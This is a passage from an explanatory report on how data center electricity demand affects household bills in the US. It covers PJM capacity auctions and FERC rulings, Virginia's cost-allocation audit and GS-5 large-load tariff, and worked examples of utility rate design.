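PJM would pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association, which is 71% above the auction cap. Buying the full amount at that price would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. PJM's board explained in *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) that PJM would buy less if utilities or data centers signed up new supply themselves, or if data centers agreed to cut their use when power is short.

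The plan did not settle who would pay. In May the board urged states to write rules that charge data centers, and warned that otherwise "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned," Utility Dive reported. Maryland's Office of People's Counsel and other state advocates protested to FERC that households could end up paying. The Maryland office also told state regulators that none of the seven Maryland data centers in the relevant forecast had a formal agreement with a utility, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. Their developers could leave without paying for plants PJM had bought for them.

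On September 29, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. It ordered further written argument on how to divide the costs, how a utility could leave the arrangement, and how much collateral power suppliers must post. It also encouraged PJM to file a new version (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*, 2026). PJM, which had planned to start taking offers on September 30, postponed the purchase. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026).

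The delay may have saved customers money. Within weeks, utilities had cut their forecasts enough to remove most of the need for the purchase, by one bank's estimate. A 15-year contract for the original amount would have stayed in force long after those cuts.

Monitoring Analytics had proposed a different design. PJM would first hold its ordinary auction without any data centers, then a second auction in which data centers buy capacity only from new plants, under 15-year contracts that bind only the data center and the plant owner. In the invented market, existing customers would go back to paying $30, or $1.0 billion a year. If new plants cost $555, the data centers would pay $1.0 billion for their 5 GW. The total would be $2.0 billion, compared with $9.9 billion in a single auction, because the existing plants would no longer receive the higher price.

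The proposal's weak point is that some of those plants may need more than $30 to stay open, and if they close, the price for existing customers rises again. A separate auction for data centers would also have to pass the tests FERC applied on October 9, when it rejected PJM's plan for an interim service for large loads and related rules for loads that bring their own capacity. FERC found that parts of the plan seemed to be outside its authority and that PJM had not shown the rest to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

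### The request to delay the December auction

PJM plans to open its capacity auction for 2029/30 on December 9, 2026. On November 18, state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone it, and the market monitor also wanted a delay. PJM's board refused. On November 27, the advocates for Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to delay the auction, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

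The advocates want a separate auction for data centers and argue that FERC may be unable to correct the results once PJM has held the auction. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), an August letter to PJM, also points out that PJM is introducing stricter checks on data center requests for its 2027 forecast, while local governments are becoming less willing to approve data centers. PJM will not finish that forecast until early 2027, so the December auction would use a forecast made before the new checks.

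PJM replied that the request was a "sweeping change" that FERC could not settle in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction. It said that data center demand is no more of a problem than the other uncertainties in its forecasts. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, said that PJM had set the auction date in November 2024 and that the price cap protects customers. She warned that removing data centers could leave PJM with too little capacity.

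The cap limits how much a delay could save. If a better forecast moved the price all the way from the cap to the floor, customers would pay $150 less per megawatt-day, or about $7.6 billion less for the year. A smaller saving is more likely, because cutting the forecast by around 6 GW, as the utilities' autumn figures suggest, would nearly close July's shortfall but might not bring the price below the cap.

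PJM's argument that data centers are like any other uncertainty is weak. The forecast peak for the 2027/28 auction was 5,250 MW higher than the year before, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase. No other type of customer now changes the forecast as much. PJM's concern about disruption is stronger, because plant owners rely on the auction schedule when deciding whether to keep plants open, and PJM has already been running late.

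### Energy prices and the Texas simulation

Demand from existing data centers also raises energy prices. Kay and colleagues estimate the national effect at 2 to 6%. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to areas near AI data centers, before and after companies release large AI models, and finds that wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected part of PJM.

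That effect is hard to attribute to AI demand alone. The same study finds that nearby fossil-fuel plants generated hundreds of gigawatt-hours more, but even 500 GWh over three months averages only about 230 MW, in a system with an average load above 92,000 MW. A congested transmission line could magnify the effect in one area. But release dates are only a rough guide to when the computers were running, because companies seldom say when they train their models.

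Texas has no capacity market, so power plants there earn most of their money by selling energy, at prices that can reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour when power is scarce. A forecast therefore affects bills less directly than in PJM, mainly when retailers sign contracts that factor in higher future prices. Data centers had raised Texas wholesale prices by less than $1 per megawatt-hour by 2025, but the effect may grow. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* that data center growth raises Texas wholesale prices by nearly 80% by 2027 in a high-demand scenario from the EIA.

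Zhou and colleagues also simulated what would happen if every data center announced in Texas were built. They placed 371 projects, totaling 38.9 GW, at their reported locations in a model of the 2030 grid. They used the model to find the cheapest mix of new plants, batteries and power lines to serve the projects, and to calculate prices from May to October using the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023. They also estimated the cost of strengthening the grid against line failures, and the household share.

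With 2023 weather, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $15 a month for a home that uses 29 kWh a day. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents, or 68%, and regulated transmission charges for the rest.

| Case | Household increase, cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 |
| Weather of 2019–2023 | 1.28–2.26 |
| Different assumed costs of a power shortage | 1.42–2.08 |
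| Gas plants allowed next to the data centers | 0.92 |

Several assumptions push the result up. In the simulation, all the projects open on time and together draw 33 to 38 GW around the clock, but ERCOT found that recent Texas data centers drew only about half the power they had requested. The simulation also leaves out the cooler half of the year, when power is usually cheaper.

If only a quarter of the announced load appears, the wholesale part of the increase falls by only about 40 percent, from 1.12 to 0.67 cents. The model adds new plants to meet whatever demand it is given, so fewer data centers probably also mean fewer new plants to hold prices down.

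The 68% is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the model prices scarcity. Under ERCOT's own rule, which raises prices as reserves run low, the wholesale part would be 0.81 cents with 2023 weather but 2.34 to 2.89 cents with the weather of the other four years. With any of those four years' weather, households would pay more than in the main case, even before transmission costs.

The price increase also depends on where new plants are built. In the main case, developers can add gas plants only at sites that already have them, so power has to reach the data centers over crowded lines. When the model can put gas plants next to the data centers, it does so at 44 of the 51 grid locations where the projects would connect, and the wholesale part of the increase falls to 0.46 cents. But if gas plants at those sites cost 50% more than elsewhere, the model again builds almost as many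 power lines as in the main case.

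## What rate cases show about cost shifting

Households pay for data center demand partly through wholesale prices. The rest of what they pay depends largely on how state commissions divide utilities' costs among customer classes in rate cases. The utility proposes the shares in a cost-of-service study, with the goal of charging each class about what it costs to serve. Consumer advocates and the industry both cite these studies and can find support in them because there are several defensible ways to divide the same costs.

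### How a utility divides its costs

A hypothetical utility serves 200,000 households and a few data centers. The households use 2.1 TWh a year, an average of 240 MW. The data centers draw a constant 400 MW, or 3.5 TWh a year. The utility's revenue requirement is $400 million, which it divides in three steps.

1. **By function.** Generation costs $240 million, transmission $60 million and distribution $100 million.
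2. **By cause.** Peak demand determines $140 million of the generation cost and all of the transmission cost. The other $100 million of generation is fuel, which depends on energy use. Of the distribution cost, $70 million is for local wires, and $30 million is for meters and billing, which depend on the number of customers.
3. **By class.** Each class pays for each kind of cost in proportion to its share of the cause. Households use 37.5% of the energy, so they pay $37.5 million for fuel. The data centers connect straight to the transmission lines, so households also pay practically all of the $100 million for distribution.

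Households' share of the remaining $200 million, the peak costs, depends on which peak the utility uses. Households draw 600 MW in the highest hour of the year, on an August evening, but average 400 MW across the highest hour of each month. Some utilities also allocate part of these costs according to total energy use.

| How the utility divides the $200 million | Households' share | Households' total cost | Data centers' total cost |
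|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in the year's highest hour | 60% | $257.5 million (12.2 cents per kWh) | $142.5 million (4.1 cents) |
| Average of 12 monthly peaks | 50% | $237.5 million (11.3 cents) | $162.5 million (4.6 cents) |
| Total energy use | 37.5% | $212.5 million (10.1 cents) | $187.5 million (5.4 cents) |

Switching from the first method to the second saves each household $100 a year, even though nobody changes how much electricity they use or builds anything new. The first method makes sense if the utility built its plants to meet demand on a few hot evenings, and the second makes sense if it also needs them in winter.

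Experts have argued for decades about how to divide a utility's costs among customer classes. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, quotes an early authority on utility economics on the "notorious disagreements" over the right method. In a rate case, each side pays for a study that favors its own class, and courts seldom overturn the commission's choice. Commissioners also have political reasons to prefer one result, since voters elect them in ten states and the governor appoints them in most others.

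A large customer can also lower its own share. Suppose the data centers know when the peak hour will come and run their backup generators during it, cutting their draw from 400 to 300 MW. Under the first method, households' share of the peak costs rises from 60 to 67%, and each household pays $67 more a year. The existing plants and lines cost the same as before, so other customers cover more of that cost. In the long run, though, a lower peak helps everyone because the utility has less to build.

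### The Virginia audit

The best public test of cost shifting comes from Virginia, the world's largest data center market. For its audit *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) hired E3 to examine the rates of Dominion and two electric cooperatives, which serve most of the state's data centers. E3 worked out its own allocation of Dominion's costs and compared it with the one Dominion uses to set rates.

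| Customer class | Generation: E3 | Generation: Dominion | Transmission: E3 | Transmission: Dominion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 40% | 41% | 53% | 55% |
| Largest customers, including most data centers | 26% | 26% | 18% | 16% |

JLARC concluded that data centers were paying their full cost of service. The two allocations differ only slightly, but where they do, Dominion's is less favorable to households. A difference of two percentage points amounts to $20 million a year on every $1 billion of transmission costs. The comparison is by customer class, and Dominion put data centers in a class with other large industrial customers, so the table can't show whether the data centers themselves covered their costs. The finding is firmer for the two cooperatives, which charge data centers separately.

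The same audit projects that household bills will rise if data centers keep growing. E3 modeled Dominion's costs with all of the expected demand and with half of it, in each case with and without compliance with the Virginia Clean Economy Act, the state's clean power law. The figures below are the monthly increases that JLARC attributes to data centers for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. They are in 2024 dollars, so they exclude general inflation.

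| Scenario | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| All expected demand, with the clean power law | $23 | $37 |
| All expected demand, without it | $22 | $33 |
| Half the expected demand, with the law | $7 | $14 |
| Half the expected demand, without it | $6 | $14 |

In 2023 such a household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission, so the increase by 2040 is between 16 and 41%. The lower figure is more plausible, because JLARC thinks that building enough plants and lines for all the expected demand would be very difficult. Even meeting half of it would be hard, since generating capacity would have to grow by 80 to 90% by 2040. The projection also assumes that regulators keep dividing costs as they do now.

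Data centers can pay the full share that a utility's formula assigns them and still raise everyone else's bills. In the invented utility, peak costs are $200 million for 1,000 MW of demand, or $200 per kilowatt. Suppose a new 200 MW data center needs plants and lines that cost $400 per kilowatt. That adds $80 million, bringing peak costs to $280 million for 1,200 MW. Households still draw 600 MW in the peak hour, so their share of these costs falls from 60% to 50%, but the amount they pay rises from $120 million to $140 million, or $100 more a year for each household.

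This is the main reason households pay more in the Virginia projection. JLARC adds two others: energy prices rise for all customers when supply is short, and a utility that imports more power is more exposed to price spikes. Creating a separate class for data centers and assigning them more of the cost of new plants would address the main cause, but not higher energy prices. Those could rise in Virginia even if the state stopped adding data centers, because the data centers might go to other PJM states instead.

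Virginia also lets most large customers buy power from a supplier other than their utility. Those that leave stop paying for the plants that the utility built expecting to serve them. Dominion estimated that if every eligible customer left, the remaining customers would pay over $600 million more a year, or about $150 for a typical household. Few data centers have left, but nearly all new ones are big enough to qualify, and the estimate will grow as more are built.

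### What one data center pays and costs

E3 has also studied individual data centers, with more favorable results. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared what Amazon's data centers pay their utilities with what it costs to serve them. The sites were in the territories of Pacific Gas & Electric in California, Dominion in Virginia, Entergy in Mississippi and the Umatilla Electric Cooperative in Oregon. Amazon paid for the study, supplied much of the data and reviewed the report before publication.

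On average, the data centers paid $33,500 per megawatt more than it cost to serve them in 2025, or $3.4 million for a 100 MW site. E3 found no utility where they paid less than it cost to serve them. For 2030 it projected a surplus of $6.1 million per site if new gas plants supply all the power, and $3.3 million if the utility also builds an equal amount of solar. In the Virginia study that CloudHQ paid for, Bertolacini and colleagues calculated a lifetime gain of $37 million for a 100 MW site, which is a similar amount per year, about $2.7 million.

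These surpluses come from a different test of fairness than the one in a rate case. A cost-of-service study divides all of a utility's costs, including those of old plants. E3's studies count only the incremental, or marginal, cost of the new customer. Suppose the data centers in the invented utility negotiate a deal to pay $100 million a year, and the utility has enough spare capacity to serve them:

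- Their marginal cost is the $62.5 million of fuel they use, so they pay **$37.5 million more** than it costs to serve them.
- Their share of all costs, by the year's highest hour, is $142.5 million, so they pay **$42.5 million less** than their share.

E3 would call this a benefit to households, since they are better off than if the data centers had never come. A consumer advocate would call it a subsidy, since households are worse off than if the data centers had paid the standard rate. Both comparisons are correct, but the marginal test is more useful for deciding whether to accept a customer, and the full-cost test for deciding what to charge one that is coming anyway.

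For 2025, Riu and colleagues generally used the cost of serving the sites from existing plants and lines, which is the cheapest case. They studied each site without modeling how it changes supply and demand on the rest of the system. Power Magazine notes that this leaves out the regional lines and new plants that many data centers together may require. The study also predates part of the recent rise in costs. Riu and colleagues acknowledge that new plants and capacity have become more expensive but expect the direction of their results to hold.

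Even at face value, the surplus is small compared with the increase projected in Virginia. If 100 such sites opened in Dominion's territory and each produced a surplus of $3.4 million a year, the $340 million total would be worth about 0.34 cents per kWh across Dominion's sales. A household using 1,000 kWh a month would save $3.40, compared with a projected increase of $14 to $37. E3 modeled both, and the results differ because its clients asked different questions. Amazon and CloudHQ asked whether a single site covers its costs, while the legislature asked how hundreds of sites would affect bills.

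### Who pays for the connection

Riu and colleagues left out lines and substations that serve only Amazon, because Amazon pays for them upfront. Elsewhere, utilities have often charged all their customers for such equipment. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025), Mike Jacobs searched a year of filings by utilities in seven PJM states and found 130 projects that connect data centers directly to the high-voltage grid. For more than 95% of the projects, utilities passed all of the connection costs on to local customers. Projects approved in 2024 totaled $4.3 billion, including $1.9 billion in Virginia and $1.3 billion in Ohio. Jacobs later found another $3 billion for 2025.

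The average project cost $33 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data centers are already increasing your energy bills* reports that many connections cost between $25 million and $100 million, and that the equipment often includes transformers on the data center's own property.

The $4.3 billion is a construction cost, not a yearly charge. With the 7% return and 40-year life from earlier examples, Virginia's $1.9 billion would add about $180 million to rates in the first year. If households paid 55% of that, as under Dominion's allocation, and the state's roughly 3.3 million households shared it equally, each would pay about $30 a year. The analysis does not subtract the transmission rates that data centers pay once they open, though any that never open would not pay them.

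Connection costs are also large enough to change E3's result, so whether a data center benefits or harms other customers can depend on who pays for its connection. At the same 7% return and 40-year life, a $33 million connection costs about $3.1 million a year, nearly as much as the $3.4 million surplus of an average Amazon site. The comparison is rough because many of the 130 projects probably serve sites larger than 100 MW.

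A Virginia case from July 2024 shows how these costs reach households. The state's largest utility asked regulators for permission to build a $23 million project for a single large data center. The regulators' staff found that without that customer the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time," according to Martin and Peskoe. The utility told the state it would recover the money through its federally regulated transmission rate. Households pay about half of the costs in that rate.

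The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides how much transmission cost a utility may collect. The state commission must let the utility pass that amount on to customers but chooses how to divide it among customer classes. Most states divide it by formulas that predate large data centers. In December 2024, FERC approved a contract under which a new data center pays for its own connection but not directly for the upgrades it requires elsewhere on the grid. The utility, AES, said it would include the cost of those upgrades in the rates that all its customers pay.

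The costs of larger regional lines are harder to assign. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of them, citing power plant closures and data center growth, mostly in Virginia. PJM divides half of such costs by each utility's share of regional demand and half by a computer simulation of who benefits. Virginia's utilities received about half of the total and Maryland's about 10%, or $500 million. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities charge an average of 66% of their transmission costs to households, who would therefore pay about $330 million for lines built partly for another state's data centers. These households also benefit, since a stronger grid is more reliable everywhere. Nobody has published how much of the spending was required by the closures and how much by the data centers.

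Making data centers pay for their connections would not be enough to prevent cost shifting. Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026) analyzes proposals that would charge large customers for grid upgrades but excuse them from ongoing transmission rates. It estimates that this could shift $33 to $47 billion of transmission costs to other customers in PJM, many times what Jacobs found. In the invented utility, the data centers pay 40% of the $60 million yearly transmission cost. If the utility excused them, each household would pay $120 more a year, so a one-time payment would have to be very large to make up for that.

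Changing the formula can also help households. In 2019 FERC let Dominion revise how it divides transmission costs among the utilities in its zone, which in effect moved costs to large customers. According to JLARC, households' transmission costs fell by about 10%.

### Contracts that only the regulator sees

Some large customers negotiate a special contract with the utility instead of paying a standard rate, and in most states the commission has to approve it. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centers and found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis.

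They give several reasons. Utilities ask for confidential treatment and commissions usually grant it, so outsiders can't calculate whether the price covers the cost. Few other parties take part, because a contract affects their bills only indirectly and hiring experts is expensive. As a result, the utility's own study is often the only evidence. Commissioners are also reluctant to block a project that the governor may already have announced.

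State rules vary. Kansas lets its regulators approve a special rate for reasons such as jobs and tax revenue, even if the rate is below cost. Mississippi has taken away its commission's power to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

One of the industry's most optimistic examples comes from Entergy Mississippi. Riu and colleagues cite statements by the company's head that Amazon will fund nearly half of the grid improvements that households would otherwise have paid for. The company had expected rates to rise 8 to 10% a year and now expects 3 to 4%. Over five years, a $100 bill would grow to about $119 instead of about $154. The claim may be true, since the company says a third of its power plants are at or near retirement and its customer base was stagnant. But no Mississippi regulator has had to test it against the contract.

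Martin and Peskoe do not estimate how much cost special contracts have shifted, and the secrecy they describe prevents anyone from doing so. They offer evidence that utilities have the motive and the opportunity to shift costs. In their clearest example of a utility acting on that motive, which does not involve a data center, Duke Energy offered one of its larger customers a contract worth a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a cheaper supplier. Internal documents, which became public only because the rival supplier sued Duke under antitrust law, showed a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers through higher rates. A data center could also overpay under a special contract, as Martin and Peskoe concede, but a utility competing for its business has little reason to overcharge it.

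### New costs and old sales

Rates stay fixed between rate cases while costs and sales change. This delay, known as regulatory lag, determines how soon customers benefit from a new data center. A surplus lowers other customers' rates only once the commission resets rates using the new sales. Riu and colleagues instead assume that the reduction is automatic, because the utility needs to collect less from those customers.

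According to *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (Burgess, 2026), an opinion article by a consultant at Current Energy Group, some utilities set rates using up-to-date costs but older, lower sales figures. Suppose a utility's costs rise from $1,200 million to $1,290 million when a data center opens, and its sales rise from 10 to 11 TWh. Its average rate would fall from 12 to about 11.7 cents per kWh if it used the new figures for both, but would rise to 12.9 cents if it divided the new costs by the old sales.

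- With new costs and new sales, the rate is $1,290 million ÷ 11 TWh = **11.7 cents**, down from 12.
- With new costs and old sales, it is $1,290 million ÷ 10 TWh = **12.9 cents**.

At 12.9 cents the utility collects $1,419 million, or $129 million more than its costs. A household that uses 29 kWh a day pays about $124 a year more than it should, and the utility keeps the gain that would go to customers under the industry's average-cost argument. Burgess's article is one expert's account and does not measure how many utilities do this.

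Lag can also distort the shares. JLARC gives the example of a utility that assigns 55% of its costs to households, based on a forecast. If data centers then grow faster than forecast, so that households cause only 52% of the costs, households overpay by $30 million a year on $1 billion of costs until the next review. If data centers grow more slowly than forecast, households underpay. Dominion's rates come up for review every one or two years, so mistakes there do not last long, but JLARC still suggests more frequent adjustments.

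### What a rate case can settle

A commission can decide who pays for a particular plant or line, and it can refuse to let a utility recover costs it should not have incurred. It can also measure whether data centers pay the full cost of their service when the utility reports them as a separate class. If they share a class with factories, as they did at Dominion when the Virginia audit was done, nobody outside the utility can calculate this. A commission could order a utility to report data centers separately without changing anyone's rates.

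A state utility commission can do little about costs that arise outside the state, such as wholesale prices and PJM's capacity charges, except divide them among customer classes.

It is also hard to tell from a rate case what bills would have been without the data centers. The utility files records of what it spent, but those records do not separate plants it would have built anyway from plants it built for new customers. To estimate the effect on bills, a commission would need to model the whole grid with and without the new demand, as E3 did for the Virginia legislature. Utilities already use such models to plan their plants. Before approving a new plant, regulators could require them to publish both results.

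## Whether new tariffs and laws protect households

A utility has usually spent the money it wants to recover by the time it files a rate case. Since early 2025, many utilities and regulators have tried to settle in advance who pays if a data center arrives late, stays smaller than planned or leaves. They mainly use large-load tariffs, which are rate schedules for very large customers. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026) lists 65 of these tariffs and related service rules, at 57 utilities in 33 states. The tariffs increasingly include upfront payments, exit fees and fixed schedules for a customer's growth, according to a Berkeley Lab and Brattle survey described in Martucci's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026).

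### The parts of a tariff

Virginia has one of the most detailed new tariffs. In November 2025, the Virginia State Corporation Commission created a rate class called GS-5 for Dominion's largest customers, starting on January 1, 2027. The terms below come from its *Final Order* (2025).

| Part | Purpose | GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Decides which customers the tariff covers | 25 MW or more on one site, with a load factor of at least 75% |
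| Contract length | Keeps the customer paying while the utility recovers its investment | 14 years, including up to four years to reach full demand |
| Minimum payment | Charges for reserved power that the customer doesn't use | 85% of contracted demand for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation |
| Collateral | Gives the utility something to keep if the customer can't pay | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit; the utility releases one-fourteenth a year |
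| Exit fee | Stops a customer from escaping the minimum by closing | The minimum charges for the rest of the contract |
| Contract reductions | Let a customer give up power it no longer needs | 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it over; 36 months' notice |

The lower minimum for generation makes sense because a utility can sell a power plant's output to someone else but can rarely reuse a substation at an empty site.

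A tariff can also make the customer pay for the lines, transformers and substation that serve only its site. Payment in advance is safest, since a developer that leaves has already covered the cost. The Virginia regulator left the division of transmission costs, and Dominion's process for connecting large customers, to separate proceedings.

GS-5 closes one gap that had worried the state legislature's auditors by requiring new customers that buy their power from a competing supplier to still pay the minimum generation charge. A data center could fairly object to paying for plants it doesn't use, but the regulator reasoned that Dominion has to plan years ahead and be ready to serve these customers if they come back.

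The contract and collateral rules apply only to customers that sign and start service in 2027 or later. Customers that Dominion served before 2016 owe no minimum payments, and some that had already chosen a competing supplier owe no minimum payments for generation.

### What a minimum payment covers

Suppose a utility builds generation that costs $100 million a year to serve a 500 MW data center, and only 200 MW of demand arrives. The last column applies to a household that uses 29 kWh a day, if the utility spreads the shortfall over 20 TWh of sales to its other customers.

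| What the data center pays for | It pays | Others pay | Per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it uses | $40 million | $60 million | $32 |
| At least 60% of its contract | $60 million | $40 million | $21 |
| At least 85% of its contract | $85 million | $15 million | $8 |

The 60% minimum therefore removes only a third of the shortfall. If the data center uses 400 MW, the minimum has no effect because the data center's use exceeds it. The data center pays $80 million and other customers pay $20 million.

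A GS-5 customer could also give three years' notice and cut its contract by 20%, to 400 MW. Its minimum would then fall to 240 MW, or $48 million a year.

Other customers pay less if the utility can sell the idle plant's capacity. In PJM, 300 MW of idle capacity with an average credit of 78% would earn about $28 million a year at July's auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, which covers 70% of the $40 million shortfall. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, it would earn only $2.5 million. If the AI boom fades, many utilities will have spare capacity to sell at the same time, and the price will be low.

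Collateral matters when the customer cannot pay. Under GS-5, a 500 MW customer would post $750 million in collateral, or $225 million with the full reduction for creditworthiness. Its minimum generation charges would total $840 million over 14 years, before transmission and distribution charges. A company with excellent credit will probably pay even without collateral, but its credit can worsen in that time, and the collateral shrinks each year.

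### When the contract ends before the plant is paid off

A $1 billion plant with a 30-year life and a 7% return costs about $103 million in its first year, before fuel, so it roughly fits the example. The yearly cost falls as the plant depreciates, adding up to $1.23 billion over the first 14 years and $2.09 billion over all 30.

A data center that used its full contract for 14 years would pay about 59% of the lifetime cost. One that paid only the minimum would cover 36%, or less if it took several years to reach full demand. If the data center then left, Dominion would still have $533 million of unrecovered investment, and the plant would cost $71 million in year 15. With a 40-year life, $650 million would remain unrecovered.

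The customer can leave after year 14, though the minimum charges continue if it stays. The effect of its leaving on other customers would depend on demand for power around 2041, which nobody can forecast reliably. A half-paid-off plant could be a bargain for them if demand is still growing, but a burden if it isn't.

### What GS-5 does not settle

A minimum payment makes a customer pay its rate, but it does not ensure that the rate is high enough. Dominion recalculated its 2024 results with the future GS-5 customers as a separate class. Those customers produced a return of 6.28% on the equipment that serves them, lower than every other class except outdoor lighting. The customers that remained in their old class produced 20.75%. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01% from the future GS-5 customers and 22.41% from those that remained.

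The comparison helps answer a question that the 2024 Virginia audit could not, because Dominion then grouped data centers with other large customers, and the group's average did not show the wide gap within it. The GS-5 customers still covered their operating costs and some return, so these figures don't show that Dominion served them at a loss. The figures also depend on Dominion's own method of dividing costs.

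The regulator ordered Dominion to bring alternatives to that method to its 2027 rate review. The title of the advocacy group Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) refers to this delay. In the same decision, the regulator raised a typical household's bill by $11.24 a month for 2026 and rejected part of Dominion's forecast of spending on data centers. It counted only projects with signed service agreements or with signed or pending construction letters.

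GS-5 also has a gap for PJM's capacity costs, which the regulator excluded from the minimum generation charge. If a forecast data center raises the auction price and then never opens, Dominion collects nothing from that customer under GS-5 to offset the increase.

Some large customers in Virginia also pay wholesale market prices for generation instead of a rate based on Dominion's costs. This can help other customers as long as enrolled customers use no more power than Dominion has to buy in the market anyway. If they use more, a market price below the standard rate shifts costs to everyone else. The regulator told Dominion to keep enrollment within this limit but did not set a formal cap.

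### Wisconsin's dedicated plants

In April 2026 the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin changed a tariff that the utility We Energies had proposed for data centers, according to the commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026). Insight on Business' *WE Energies rate request for data centers OK'd* reports that the commission lowered the size threshold from 500 to 100 MW and lengthened the minimum first term to 15 years.

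VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators* reports that large data centers will pay the whole cost of the new plants they need, but adds that the full arrangement is more complex. On those terms, the data center in the example would owe the full $100 million a year whether its demand reached 200 MW or 500 MW. Other customers would risk paying for the plants mainly after the contract ended. Tying plants to a customer also makes their cost easier to trace, since the utility doesn't have to divide the cost of a shared fleet.

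Another Wisconsin utility, Alliant, instead asked the commission to approve a contract with one customer under a tariff that dates from 2000, WisPolitics reports. A single contract can fit a customer more closely, but Martin and Peskoe found in their review of special contracts that outsiders seldom see enough information to check the price.

Wisconsin's arrangements have also drawn a complaint from Microsoft, which told FERC that certain data center agreements in the state fail to protect ratepayers (Howland, 2026, *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*).

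### State laws

Legislatures can set minimum terms that a utility cannot waive in negotiations. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 directs regulators to put customers above 20 MW in their own class, with contracts of at least ten years and minimum payments. It leaves the division of costs to the regulator, so its effect depends on later rate cases.

Texas's Senate Bill 6 deals more with the grid than with rates. It makes developers disclose duplicate requests and, when a shortage forces wider blackouts, lets utilities cut off large customers that connect after 2025. The Public Utility Commission of Texas had to write the detailed connection rules. In September it dropped a nonrefundable fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Dropping the fee weakens the screening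 of speculative projects, because a refundable deposit costs a speculator little more than the interest on it.

Laws aimed at data centers don't all protect households. *Policy and Cost Allocation Considerations for Large Electric Load Interconnections* (Anderson, Dave and colleagues, 2026), a review of state policies, lists tax incentives alongside rate rules and permit and reporting requirements. Mississippi reduced protection for households by removing its utility commission's power to review data center contracts.

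### Bringing new power or accepting cuts

Tariffs determine who pays for a power plant, but requiring data centers to bring their own generation, or to use less when power is short, can limit how many plants the rest of the system needs. Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, argue that data centers that agree to cut their power use when told to, with batteries or on-site generators as backup, can connect sooner and more cheaply.

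These rules could also hold down market prices. In the hypothetical auction described earlier, 5 GW of data center demand raised existing customers' yearly cost from $1.0 billion to $9.4 billion. If the data centers agreed to shut off all 5 GW at the peak, and the grid operator left that demand out of the amount it had to buy, the cost would stay at $1.0 billion. New plants would have a similar effect if they opened at the same time as the data centers, but if they opened two years late, the price would stay high until then.

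Regulators have struggled to write such a rule. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have curtailed large loads without matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

### FERC's large-load rules

In October 2025 the Energy Department directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of US demand, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, by the lawyers Wilson and Li (2026). The orders define a large load as a new customer of 50 MW or more that connects above 69 kilovolts.

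FERC did not prescribe one tariff but described what it wants:

- Grid operators should study requests within 60 to 90 days and ask for rising financial commitments, to discourage speculation.
- They should publish the cost of the grid upgrades that large loads require.
- A standard "cost recovery agreement" should commit whoever buys transmission for a data center to a minimum payment toward those upgrades, even if the data center never opens.
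- Customers that can cut their use should have cheaper or faster forms of service to choose from.

The agreements would require minimum payments for transmission upgrades, as GS-5 does for generation. They would not specify how to divide the costs above the minimum. In July, consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's order to PJM does not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

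Five of the grid operators had filed plans by mid-November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and cost disclosure (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These proposals protect no one until FERC accepts them. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, is furthest ahead because FERC has already approved its process for large loads.

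The Energy Department has also asked for better records. In an October filing on PJM, it said that tracking whether projects open, shrink or get cancelled would help charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The same records would show how many contracted data centers get built.

### The White House pledge

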